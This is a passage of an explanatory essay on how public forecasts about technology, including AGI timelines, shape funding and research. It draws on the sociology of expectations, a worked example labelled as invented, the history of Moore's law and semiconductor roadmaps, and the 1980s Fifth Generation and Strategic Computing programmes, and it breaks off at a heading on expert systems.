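# How expectations about transformative AI shape investment and research

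## How stated expectations change what people do

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the definition is based on effects, one very general system might qualify, and so might a large number of narrow ones. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an older and more contested term. It usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels in 2023 instead of a single threshold.

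A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Some forecasters give a single year, some give a median (the date by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have arrived), and some spread their probability over decades. Because definitions differ, two people can give dates ten years apart while expecting much the same AI capabilities in any given year. Timelines can also affect when AGI arrives, because that depends partly on how much money, computing power and talent people put into building it, and they decide how much partly by reading timelines.

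Sociologists of expectations study this kind of feedback. "Expectation" here means a publicly stated claim about a technology's future that others can act on, whether or not its author believes it. These sociologists ask who made the claim, who heard it and what they then did, while forecasters ask whether it is right. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as a move from looking into the future to looking at it. They study how people use talk of the future to gather resources, coordinate work and cope with uncertainty.

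The sociology of expectations grew up in the Netherlands and Britain, within science and technology studies, the social study of research and engineering. Its founding text is Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), whose central claim is that people convert promises into requirements, at several connected levels. According to Brown and Michael, Van Lente later treated a technological promise as a tacit contract that can draw attention, guide effort and make actions legitimate. He also borrowed the term "ideograph" from the rhetorician Michael McGee, who used it for words such as "justice" or "freedom" that command loyalty while staying vague. "Progress" works the same way for technology, so a speaker who ties a project to progress can leave the burden of argument with whoever objects. By 2006 the field had enough researchers for the journal *Technology Analysis & Strategic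 Management* to publish an editorial on it by four of them, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006).

### The promise-requirement cycle

In a 1998 study of membrane technology, subtitled "From Rhetorics to Social Reality", Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip worked out how promises become requirements. A membrane here is a thin film that lets some molecules through and holds others back. Engineers use membranes to remove salt from seawater, waste products from blood and water from milk. These were once largely separate trades with separate customers. People talked about "membrane technology" as a single field with a future of its own before they built it.

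The cycle starts when someone makes a promise. Membrane researchers, for example, could promise that their films would separate mixtures without boiling them, saving much of the energy that distillation uses. The promise was general enough to cover desalination, dialysis and gas separation, so a success in any one of them counted as evidence for the others.

Other people then have to take a position. Before anyone had made the promise about membranes, a firm that makes distillation equipment could ignore them without deciding anything. Once its rivals and customers have heard the promise, doing nothing becomes a bet that the promise is false, and some manager may have to defend that bet. Even a manager who doubts the promise may fund a small membrane group, because it costs little and protects the firm if the promise comes true. A ministry official whose counterparts abroad are funding the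 field faces much the same choice. The definition of an expectation leaves out belief because people who all privately doubt a promise can still spend money on it, provided each of them thinks the others might act.

If enough people take the promise seriously, they move from discussing whether to pursue it to discussing how, and a research agenda forms. A membrane that saves energy in principle has to let water through quickly, hold back the right molecules, resist clogging, survive repeated cleaning and cost little to replace. The promise becomes a requirement as each of these becomes a research problem that someone is expected to work on. In *The past futures of TS promises*, Joly and Le Renard (2021) make a related point about technological promises in general, that they help create a horizon in which the new technology appears necessary.

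A promise that wins support brings researchers both funding and obligations. In the 1980s, for example, the Dutch government ran a dedicated research programme on membranes, and the groups it funded owed it results. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown 2003) describes the outcome of such processes as a web of mutually binding obligations among innovators, investors, consumers and regulators. People bound by these obligations see a failed experiment as a shortfall against the agenda, and seldom as evidence against the promise. Partial results then give researchers a basis for new promises, and the cycle repeats.

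The membrane case shows how a shared promise can organise a field, but the large markets that membranes found do not establish that the promise made them work. The United States government had paid for research on desalination membranes in the 1960s, well before the Dutch programme, because it wanted fresh water. Part of the later progress would probably have come without any talk of a unified field.

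The cycle can also break, often quickly. Brown, drawing on van Lente's thesis, explains that as problems mount, advocates have to promote the technology harder to keep their allies, so public confidence stays high while private doubt grows. Eventually the promise takes too much effort to keep up and suddenly collapses. Brown's example is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. Genetic modification of pigs revived the idea in the early 1990s, and one leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Results in animals were disappointing, however, and the drug company Novartis then abruptly withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

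### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the engineers behind nuclear missile guidance, describes how uncertainty about a technology varies with distance from the laboratory. Uncertainty is high among the people who produce the knowledge, because they have watched tests go wrong. It is lower among those who use the knowledge without making it, such as programme managers and sponsors, and rises again among outsiders who distrust the institution or back a rival technology. The "certainty trough" is the dip in uncertainty among the middle group, who are more confident in the technology than the people closest to it.

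Brown and Michael tested the idea against interviews with researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives who had lived through the enthusiasm for transplanting pig organs. A regulator remembered that whole-organ transplants "did seem to be just round the corner". By the time of the interviews, almost everyone agreed that those hopes had been naive, but they disagreed about whether the lesson applied to embryonic stem cells, then the newer promise. A researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh expected stem cells to run into the same obstacles. A kidney surgeon who had worked on xenotransplantation did not, because putting a pig kidney into a human being, in the surgeon's view, goes against basic biology and using stem cells does not. The chair of a kidney patients' organisation said that patients believed stem cells had overtaken animal organs.

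Brown and Michael call their fieldwork a small snapshot, but they use it to amend the idea of the certainty trough in two ways that matter for AI. They noticed that the trough narrows over time, as users of a technology meet the difficulties its makers already knew about. They also saw scientists move in and out of it. A researcher who is cautious at the bench may speak with great certainty to investors without feeling any contradiction, because, Brown and Michael argue, a scientist acting as an entrepreneur is a user of their own research. This description fits the heads of AI companies well, since they both oversee research and raise money for it, so an insider's public timeline does not necessarily reflect the view in the laboratory.

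Myanna Lahsen's work raises a more serious objection to MacKenzie's diagram. She observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them, and found it hard to separate producers from users, since several groups at several sites build each model. She also found that some users were better than the modellers at identifying a model's shortcomings. That undercuts an assumption readers of the diagram easily make, that the people nearest the work are the best judges of it. The diagram is a fair guide to how sure people will sound, but a much weaker guide to whether they are right.

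People's positions also affect who bears the consequences of an error. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs gain as soon as a share price rises, while investors, patients and public bodies usually suffer from a failure years later. Brown's example is deCODE, a company set up to exploit Iceland's genetic records. Those promoting it had little reason to temper their promises, and many Icelanders, encouraged by their government, put personal savings into its shares. After the company listed, the shares lost more than nine-tenths of their value.

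### The hype cycle

The best-known picture of how expectations move over time comes from Gartner, a consultancy that sells reports placing technologies on a curve with five phases. A breakthrough or product launch gets people talking (the Innovation Trigger), and use grows while enthusiasm runs ahead of proof (the Peak of Inflated Expectations). Early adopters then report poor performance and low returns (the Trough of Disillusionment). A Slope of Enlightenment and a Plateau of Productivity follow, as the remaining users learn what the technology is good for. Gartner introduced the curve in 1995. Fosdick (1992) had already drawn a "hype curve" for a trade magazine in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, and he maintains that Gartner took the idea from him, often without credit. Gartner's trough, a period when expectations are low, is unrelated to MacKenzie's, which is a group of people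 whose doubts are low.

The hype cycle is a poor description of technologies in general. The Economist's *Free exchange* column extended work by the investor Michael Mullany, tracing what became of the technologies Gartner had placed on the cycle over the years. It found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Many came into wide use without those ups and downs, and others boomed and then went bust. The column also quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who objects that the placements are "vibe-based data", so the estimate of a fifth is uncertain. Gartner lists only technologies that have already attracted attention, so the share among all new technologies could be even lower.

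Sociologists also had doubts. At the Expectations Network's *Expectations in Science & Technology* (2003), a workshop in Utrecht, one session was titled with the question of whether cycles of hype and disappointment are a general phenomenon. Brown and Michael found circular reasoning in their interviewees' accounts of early optimism and later obstruction. People infer that a technology is young from the high hopes around it, then explain those hopes by its youth. Using Gartner's curve as a forecast raises the same problem, because the only evidence that a technology has passed its peak is that people have become less excited about it. A recovery may lie ahead, the technology may be dying, or the mood may have dipped temporarily. In August 2024 Gartner (2024) declared that generative AI, which produces text and images, was past the Peak of Inflated Expectations, but spending on it kept rising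 for at least two years.

Expectations and funding sometimes rise together and then fall together, but any later recovery needs a separate explanation.

### Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and merely accurate forecasts

A forecast can affect its own accuracy. To tell whether it did, one can compare the prediction with what happened and with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had nobody made or believed the forecast. If all three agree, the forecast was merely accurate, like a correct prediction of an eclipse. If the outcome matches the prediction, or moves towards it, only because people acted on it, the forecast was self-fulfilling. If the prediction would have held but failed because people acted on it, the forecast was self-defeating. People looking back can see the prediction and the outcome but not the counterfactual, so a self-fulfilling forecast looks to them just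 like a shrewd one.

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. He gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Merton reserved the term for beliefs that start out false. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) treats self-confirming belief as a normal part of social life. Following the sociologist Barry Barnes, he uses the example of money, which works only while enough people expect it to keep working. Belief in a technology's future can also confirm itself, because it encourages inventors to work on the technology, investors to back it and users to adopt it. MacKenzie's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a microchip, which guided the decisions of the firms that kept it true. He adds that belief has limits, because the physical world and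 other people do not always conform to expectations.

Merton had described the opposite case, a prediction that helps to defeat itself, in 1936. Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer helped spur workers to organise, and their organisations slowed the process he had predicted. People who warn that a technology will cause a catastrophe usually hope that others will act to prevent it. But a warning is also a claim about how powerful the technology will be, and Brown argues that talk of promise and talk of danger inflate each other. An investor who hears that a machine could overturn society may conclude that it is worth owning. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, applies the sociology of expectations to AI and asks why pessimistic stories about it have spread so well.

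A published forecast can be right, and not just by luck, even when people react to it. Two 1954 papers showed this, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, a social scientist who later became a pioneer of AI. The three were colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and had discussed the problem. Simon used the example of an election poll. Let P be the share of the vote that a pollster publishes for a candidate, and let f(P) be the share the candidate then receives, after some voters have joined the likely winner or rallied to the underdog. Both shares lie between 0 and 100 per cent. If f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the published figure never causes a sudden jump in the vote, its graph must somewhere cross the line on which the published figure equals the result. A pollster who publishes the figure at that crossing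 will be right. Finding that figure requires knowing how people will react, and forecasters of new technologies know very little about that.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A goal needs 100 units of work. With no forecast, people put in 5 units a year and finish in 20 years. Someone then publishes a forecast that the goal is T years away, and everyone believes it. A nearer date attracts more money and talent, so yearly effort becomes 5 + 60/T units.

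A forecast of 20 years would be exactly right if nobody read it. But people do read it, effort rises to 8 units a year, and they finish in 12.5 years. If the forecaster learns from this and publishes 12.5 years instead, the work takes about 10.2. A forecast of 10.2 years leads to about 9.2, and further revisions bring the result closer to 8. A forecast of 8 years draws 12.5 units of effort a year, which completes the 100 units of work in 8 years. This is Simon's crossing point, where the forecast comes true, even though the work would have taken 20 years without it.

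Over the T years up to the forecast date, belief adds 60/T units a year, or 60 units in total regardless of T. Ordinary effort adds 5T units. The forecast therefore comes true only if 5T + 60 equals the size of the goal, which makes T 8 for a goal of 100 units and 68 for a goal of 400.

| Size of the goal | Forecast | Effort per year | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 5 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 years | 8 | 12.5 |
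| 100 | 8 years | 12.5 | 8 |
| 100 | 4 years | 20 | 5 |
| 400 | none | 5 | 80 |
| 400 | 8 years | 12.5 | 32 |
| 400 | 68 years | 5.9 | 68 |

If the goal instead needs 400 units and the forecaster, underestimating the difficulty, still says 8 years, effort rises to 12.5 units a year and the work takes 32 years. The forecast is off by 24 years, but the work finishes 48 years sooner than it would have without a forecast. A critic who points to the missed date is right about the forecast but may still be wrong about its influence. In the row for a 4-year forecast of the smaller goal, the work finishes a year late, but still 15 years sooner than it would have without a forecast.

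These calculations assume that backers keep up their support for 24 years after the forecast date has passed, which few do. Suppose they give up in year 8 instead, with 100 of the 400 units done. If effort returns to the earlier 5 units a year, the remaining 300 take another 60 years, for a total of 68, which is still less than 80. If disappointment pushes effort below the old level, say to 3 units a year because the field's name now puts funders off, the remaining units take 100 years. The total is then 108 years, so the forecast has delayed the goal by 28. The break-even point is about 4.2 units a year, so a fairly mild backlash is enough to erase the gain. The example also ignores that engineers who move to this goal stop working on another one.

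### Three questions for each case

Real cases come without a formula for effort, and each of them happens only once. Three questions do the work of the formula.

Evidence that a forecast changed what people did should name people or institutions that acted on it and could have decided otherwise, such as an investor who bought shares or a ministry that opened a programme. Newspaper excitement alone does not count. It helps to know whether those who acted believed the forecast or only feared that a rival did, because people who are hedging tend to commit less and leave sooner.

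Money can flow into a field without changing the outcome much if it cannot remove the obstacle or if it mostly bids up the pay of the same few specialists. The invented example assumes that every unit of effort counts equally, which is often untrue in a laboratory.

The hardest question is whether the outcome would have happened without the forecast, because once one technology succeeds, we can't see how the alternatives would have developed. MacKenzie observes that technologies improve as people adopt them, so the winner may have become the best available because it won. He advises historians to explain how it became superior while suspending judgement on whether that was inevitable. The evidence is indirect: the trend before the forecast was published, the progress of people who never heard it or did not believe it, and any other motive that would have funded the work, as the need for fresh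 water funded early membranes.

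## Moore's law: a forecast that became an industry schedule

Moore's law, MacKenzie's example of a belief that helps to confirm itself, began as a ten-year forecast in a trade magazine. In 1965 *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, what would happen to silicon components over the next decade. He wrote about the integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon carrying many transistors and other parts that engineers would otherwise wire together by hand. These chips still cost more than the separate parts. The lithography specialist Chris Mack writes in *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) that their only real customers were NASA and the US military. Moore wanted to show that integrated circuits would become the cheaper option.

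Moore's argument in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965) was about cost. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. Past some number, though, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. The lowest-cost number had roughly doubled every year, judging by five data points that began with a single transistor in 1959. Moore extended the trend for ten years and projected 65,000 components in 1975, while admitting that the rate was less certain over the longer term.

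In 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded in 1968, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, half the number he had forecast, or nine doublings instead of ten. In a conference speech that year, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore explained the growth since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area, which together gave a 640-fold increase. The trend line implied a 65,000-fold increase, so the remaining factor of about 100 had to come from cleverer design that wasted less space between components.

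Moore thought clever design had little left to contribute. Intel's new memory chips, which were charge-coupled devices (CCDs), wasted almost no space, and he expected at most another factor of four from better packing. He therefore forecast that the number of components on a chip would be doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. That is close to the rate implied by 640-fold growth over sixteen years, which is a doubling every 21 months.

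### A law with several meanings

By 2005 Moore was calling his law a self-fulfilling prophecy. He said in an interview for Intel that firms now planned on the rate continuing, and that they all recognised that anyone who moved more slowly would fall behind. Mack takes the same view. This explanation only works if firms had a fixed prediction to fulfil, and for the first fifteen years or so they didn't.

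In 1965 Moore forecast the number of components per chip that would give the lowest cost per component. In 1975 he plotted the most complex chips instead. By the early 1980s engineers applied the law to the density of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and later to the transistor count or speed of microprocessors. Moore never stated the best-known version, a doubling every eighteen months. He thought it came from an Intel colleague, Dave House, who had combined the two-year doubling with the growing speed of transistors to estimate computer performance.

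Early progress was also less smooth than the record suggests. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because, as he explained in 1979, it was hard to find any products from those years that came near the possible limit, and the chips that did exist would have fallen below the line. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, printed the same graph under a more general label in two widely read magazine articles, and readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. Charge-coupled devices (CCDs) then failed as memory chips because background radiation caused errors in them. Moore had expected the slowdown to take until the end of the decade. It came almost at once, so his new rate was right but his component counts were too high.

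The density of 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s fits a doubling about every 26 months, a curve that explains 76 per cent of the variation. But nobody had committed to 26 months in advance. Moore had said "about two years", and people took whatever rate the industry then achieved to be his law. Such a loose forecast is hard to prove wrong, which weakens the claim that belief in it kept the industry on schedule.

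### Why Intel needed others to believe it

In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, the historian Lécuyer (2020) argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for pushing innovation, selling Fairchild's and Intel's chips, and beating other chip makers. Moore later called the 1965 forecast "a lucky guess" and said he doubted that anyone had planned a business around the 1975 one. But modest recollections thirty or forty years later are weak evidence. Lécuyer's account is probably nearer the truth for the later decades, when Intel had a clear reason to promote the law.

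Intel could not keep up the pace alone. Chip makers use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, a process called lithography. A finer pattern may need a new light source, new lenses, new masks (the stencils that carry the pattern) and a new light-sensitive coating, all made by different companies. Nobody buys the coating until the machine is ready, and the machine doesn't work without the coating. Such a technology takes fifteen to twenty years to get from the laboratory to the factory, according to *Technology Roadmapping in der Halbleiterindustrie* (Schubert, 2007). A supplier has to start long before anyone places an order, so it needs some idea of when the other companies will be ready.

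Lécuyer writes that Moore and his closest associates promoted Moore's law throughout the microelectronics community and helped to establish the technology roadmaps that turned it into a schedule. The immediate worry was Japan, whose chip makers had overtaken the Americans in market share in the mid-1980s. American firms had set up a joint research body, SEMATECH, in 1987, and in November 1992 it organised the workshop that produced the first roadmap. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, published fuller national editions in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and from 1999 the group issued an international edition every two years.

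The foreword to the 1994 edition warned of a "significant danger" that the American industry would lose its historical rate of progress without a common vision. By then, firms felt obliged to keep up the rate Moore had observed, which is the step from promise to requirement that Van Lente described.

### What a roadmap specified

Each edition covered the next fifteen years, or about five generations of chips. According to Irei's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, the target in the early editions was to quadruple the capacity of a DRAM chip every three years. This meant doubling it every eighteen months, which was faster than Moore's 1975 forecast. The first four columns below come from the headline table of the 1994 edition. The last column shows when microprocessors reached each size, or one slightly smaller. A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre.

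| Target year | Smallest feature (micrometres) | Bits per DRAM chip | Processor transistors per square centimetre | Year microprocessors got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 million | 4 million | 1995 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 million | 7 million | 1998 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 billion | 13 million | 1999 |
| 2004 | 0.13 | 4 billion | 25 million | 2001 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 billion | 50 million | 2004 |
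| 2010 | 0.07 | 64 billion | 90 million | 2006 |

Working groups of engineers then broke these targets down into requirements for each part of the process, such as the thickness of an insulating layer, the supply voltage or the number of defects a wafer could have. They coloured the cells of their tables white if a solution existed and manufacturers were refining it, yellow if a solution was known, and red if nobody yet knew how to meet the requirement in a factory. Engineers called the point where a table turned red the "redbrick wall".

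A supplier could find its row and see what its customers would want and when. Researchers looking for a problem worth funding could start with the red cells. The planners in 1994 expected companies to pay for the first two generations themselves and the whole research community to share the next two. Universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead on the fifth, where there might be no known solution.

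For example, the 2001 edition marked in red, meaning no manufacturing solution was known, the size that the DRAM cell, which stores one bit, would need to reach in twelve years. Researchers found a solution by 2007, a radical change in the structure of the transistor, and the industry had got past the limit by 2013. Meanwhile, the planners slowed the schedule in 2003 and 2005, sped it up in 2007 and 2009, and slowed it again from 2011. They could do so easily because, as Irei points out, the roadmap had no budget or execution plan, and no person or organisation was responsible for meeting its milestones.

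### Firms that trusted the dates

People in the industry did not treat the roadmap as a forecast. Schubert and his colleagues interviewed managers at chip makers, suppliers and research consortia, and one consortium manager called the roadmap a successful process that was "completely unable to predict anything". A manager at a supplier called the timing "fake". He said that every firm had a faster private roadmap, and that they made the official one a little slow so they could beat it. The table above is consistent with a deliberately slow roadmap, since microprocessors reached the 2010 feature size four years early. The comparison is loose, because the target years referred to the first shipments of DRAM chips. The planners may also have just been too cautious.

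The private roadmaps that chip makers and suppliers compared one to one were more binding than the public one, and purchase orders were decisive. SVGL, an American maker of lithography machines, worked to meet the public roadmap's targets for machines that used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). In June 1999 five partners withdrew from the programme. SVGL attributed this partly to its own delays and partly to changes in what the partners wanted. Chip makers had found that they could keep using improved versions of the older 248-nanometre machines. SVGL later sold itself to its Dutch competitor ASML.

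The roadmap did worse with the next wavelength, 157 nanometres. The 2001 edition favoured it for a coming generation of chips, and the 2003 edition still listed it as a preferred option for the generation after that. In May 2003 Intel announced it was dropping the technology. The other chip makers and suppliers soon gave up too, after spending several hundred million dollars. Schubert accepts that Moore's law is self-fulfilling but thinks the roadmap was not, because powerful firms, mainly Intel in lithography, still had to make its predictions come true.

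### Whether chips would have shrunk anyway

Much of the progress probably owed little to anyone's belief in Moore's law. The trend was six years old when Moore published it. It then slowed in the 1970s, despite his forecast of a doubling every year, because designers were running out of wasted space on the chip to remove.

Competition also explains much of why the industry kept to Moore's law. The cost of making a memory chip falls quickly with volume, so the first firms to sell a new generation can undercut later entrants. In the late 1970s American firms tried ambitious new techniques for the 64K DRAM, hoping to get a head start on the next generation, and ran into delays. In earlier years the whole industry would have waited for them. But Japanese firms, fresh from a research programme that their government had supported with a quarter of a billion dollars, upgraded their previous design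 and reached the market almost two years before most of their American rivals. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world DRAM market. The episode kept the industry on Moore's curve, and would have done so even if Moore had never made his forecast.

Competition does not solve the suppliers' problem, however, because a company that makes coatings may know that it has to hurry without knowing which wavelength to prepare for, or for what year. This is where a shared schedule is most likely to have changed the outcome, by getting dozens of separate investments ready at about the same time. How much it changed is unclear. Irei looked for an effect in the roadmaps' own documents and found it hard to show cause and effect, since about a thousand people drew up the roadmap and far more did the research elsewhere. On this evidence, chips would have shrunk without the forecast, though probably less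 evenly and with more years in which one missing part delayed the rest.

### The last roadmap

The schedule worked as long as each step was physically possible and earned enough to fund the next. Anyone comparing Moore's law with AI scaling laws has to check whether both conditions hold for AI. Mack explains that the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon hardly changed for decades. The share of usable chips rose from about 20 per cent in the 1970s to between 80 and 90 per cent. Larger wafers spread the cost of many steps over more chips. Lithography machines became 100 times as expensive over 35 years, but also 100 times as fast. When the cost per area stays the same, doubling the number of transistors in that area halves the cost of each one. Customers had good reason to buy every new generation, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a relationship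 known as Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard.

Dennard scaling broke down in the early 2000s. Below about 100 nanometres, current leaked through transistors even when they were off, and engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Shrinking a transistor no longer made it both faster and more efficient. In the decade to 2015, the cost of finished silicon per unit of area rose by about 10 per cent a year, mainly because of lithography. Transistor area shrank by about 25 per cent a year, so on these figures the cost of a transistor still fell by roughly 17 per cent a year, but Mack thought that 2015 might be the year when it began to rise. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which the industry had once expected in 2004, was still not ready, and chip makers were printing their finest layers in two passes.

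A leading factory cost about 14 billion dollars by then, and few firms could afford one. The technology site Hexus reported that the number of companies making the most advanced transistors fell from 19 in 2001 to four in 2016: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. Each had its own roadmap and did not want to work on a joint one. With so few chip makers left, suppliers could also learn what they needed by talking to each customer directly.

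The Semiconductor Industry Association released the final international edition of the roadmap in July 2016. Its contributors expected that by 2021 it would no longer be economical to make transistors smaller and that manufacturers would stack them vertically instead, as Physics Today reported in *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). According to HPCwire, the executive summary still said that Moore's law would continue for some time, a claim that was easier to defend once the law covered stacked transistors as well as smaller ones. The engineering society IEEE continued the series as a broader roadmap for devices and whole systems. Chip makers have kept packing transistors more densely since then, but they no longer follow a timetable that the whole industry draws up together.

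## The Fifth Generation project and the expert-systems boom, 1981–1993

Moore had five data points to extrapolate, but the founders of artificial intelligence made their forecasts without a comparable trend. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

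Muehlhauser (2016) traced these forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy and found that later writers often exaggerate them. Simon's sentence comes from a passage in which he argued that people would keep the advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed the most extreme forecast, a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", to Minsky, but he denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within twenty years and 42 per cent thought they would take more than fifty.

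In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the British government and put its real benefits at least 25 years away. The government then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. Withdrawing funding on such advice also makes slow progress more likely. In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) cut its AI spending at about the same time. Many histories call this the first "AI winter", a period of declining funding and interest. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, disagrees in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, arguing that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s. The cuts did make researchers more careful. Muehlhauser found few experts after 1973 who discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, and the hopes of the early 1980s were mostly for narrow programs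 that companies could use.

### Japan's plan

The next large promise came from Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had spent years helping the country's computer makers catch up with foreign rivals. By 1979 they had largely done so, and the ministry set up a committee to choose a project in which Japan would lead. Its members held more than a hundred meetings and presented their plan at an international conference in October 1981. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relays an explanation of the name from Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers. The first four generations of computers were distinguished by their parts (vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very-large-scale integrated circuits), while the fifth would be distinguished by how it worked.

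The project's designers chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer derives the answers. For example, given a list of everyone's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can find everyone's grandparents without step-by-step instructions. Each deduction is called an inference. The committee aimed to have, in about ten years, a thousand-processor prototype that could make between 100 million and a billion inferences a second. In 1982, MITI founded a research institute, ICOT, to build it.

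Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, told *Creative Computing* (1984) that it was not seeking short-term benefits, which companies could pursue on their own. National standing mattered more to the project. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro recalled in *Report* (1992) that it was originally meant to answer the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas.

### How the plan became a threat

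American politicians heard about the project largely from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983) they argued that Japan was about to take over artificial intelligence, an American invention. Feigenbaum called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He had a stake in such a program, since DARPA had long funded his research and he co-founded three companies in the field. But the fear had some basis, because Japanese firms had just taken most of the market for the newest memory chips.

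The main history of the American response is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), which DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. It reports that Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, already wanted a large new programme. He thought that chips, computer designs and AI were ready for rapid progress and that universities had been short of money since the 1970s. In his September 1982 proposal, he justified the cost by claiming that Japan planned to outspend the United States five to one on general AI technology.

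Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, then went to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and heading in the wrong direction. Cooper still used the Japanese threat to lobby Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", he later admitted, and he said he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members. It worked so well that a leading congressional staff member urged him to ask for substantially more than the 50 million dollars he wanted for the first year. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983.

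Cooper did not believe the forecast, but Congress did, so he could use it. Japan had spent little by then. The first three years of its project cost about 8 billion yen, or roughly 60 million dollars at the exchange rate used in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). DARPA planned to spend about 600 million dollars in the first phase of its Strategic Computing Initiative.

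A group of American companies had already responded on their own by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint research company, in January 1983. In 1984, Congress passed a law that limited the antitrust risk of such ventures.

In Britain, a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a national programme in 1982, and the government accepted most of its advice in April 1983. In that day's debate, Lord Avebury asked how much Japan was spending (Hansard, 1983). Lord Trefgarne replied for the government that he had no reliable figures beyond those in Alvey's report, but was sure the sum was "fairly substantial".

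| Programme | Start | Money | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 | 54 billion yen over 11 years, about $417 million | A thousand-processor prototype for logical inference |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years | Machine intelligence, with three military applications |
| MCC (US companies) | 1983 | Nearly $70 million a year by 1985 | Joint research to match Japan's government-industry projects |
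| Alvey (UK) | 1983 | £350 million over five years, about £200 million of it public | Joint research in software, chips, interfaces and knowledge-based systems, leading to products |

DARPA would probably have started a programme even without the Japanese scare, because Kahn had his own reasons for one and the Reagan administration was raising defence spending across the board. The scare seems to have affected the size of the budget and how quickly Congress approved it. In Britain, it may have determined whether there was a programme at all. Georghiou (2018), one of Alvey's official evaluators, finds it remarkable in *To every thing there is a season* that Margaret Thatcher's government, which disliked subsidising industry, backed a programme of that size.

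### Promises with dates on them

Kahn wanted to fund promising research and see what came of it. He compared the work to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have said in advance what they would find. Cooper thought Congress would never pay for that. He insisted on military applications and a timetable, and had Lynn Conway, a newly hired computer scientist, rewrite the plan while Kahn was in hospital.

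The plan of October 1983 had three applications, one for each military service: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. Outside experts filled in the dates and were told to be ambitious but realistic. The vehicle was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, plan its own route and report what it had seen. The planners calculated that this would take a program of about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. Programs of the day had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second.

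With these figures, Kahn's hopes became requirements, as in Van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, and engineers had to design the vehicle around software that nobody had yet written. Two members of a Defense Science Board panel published a dissent in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money. One of them, Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers, doubted that AI was ready and feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems they could not yet solve.

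### Expert systems for sale

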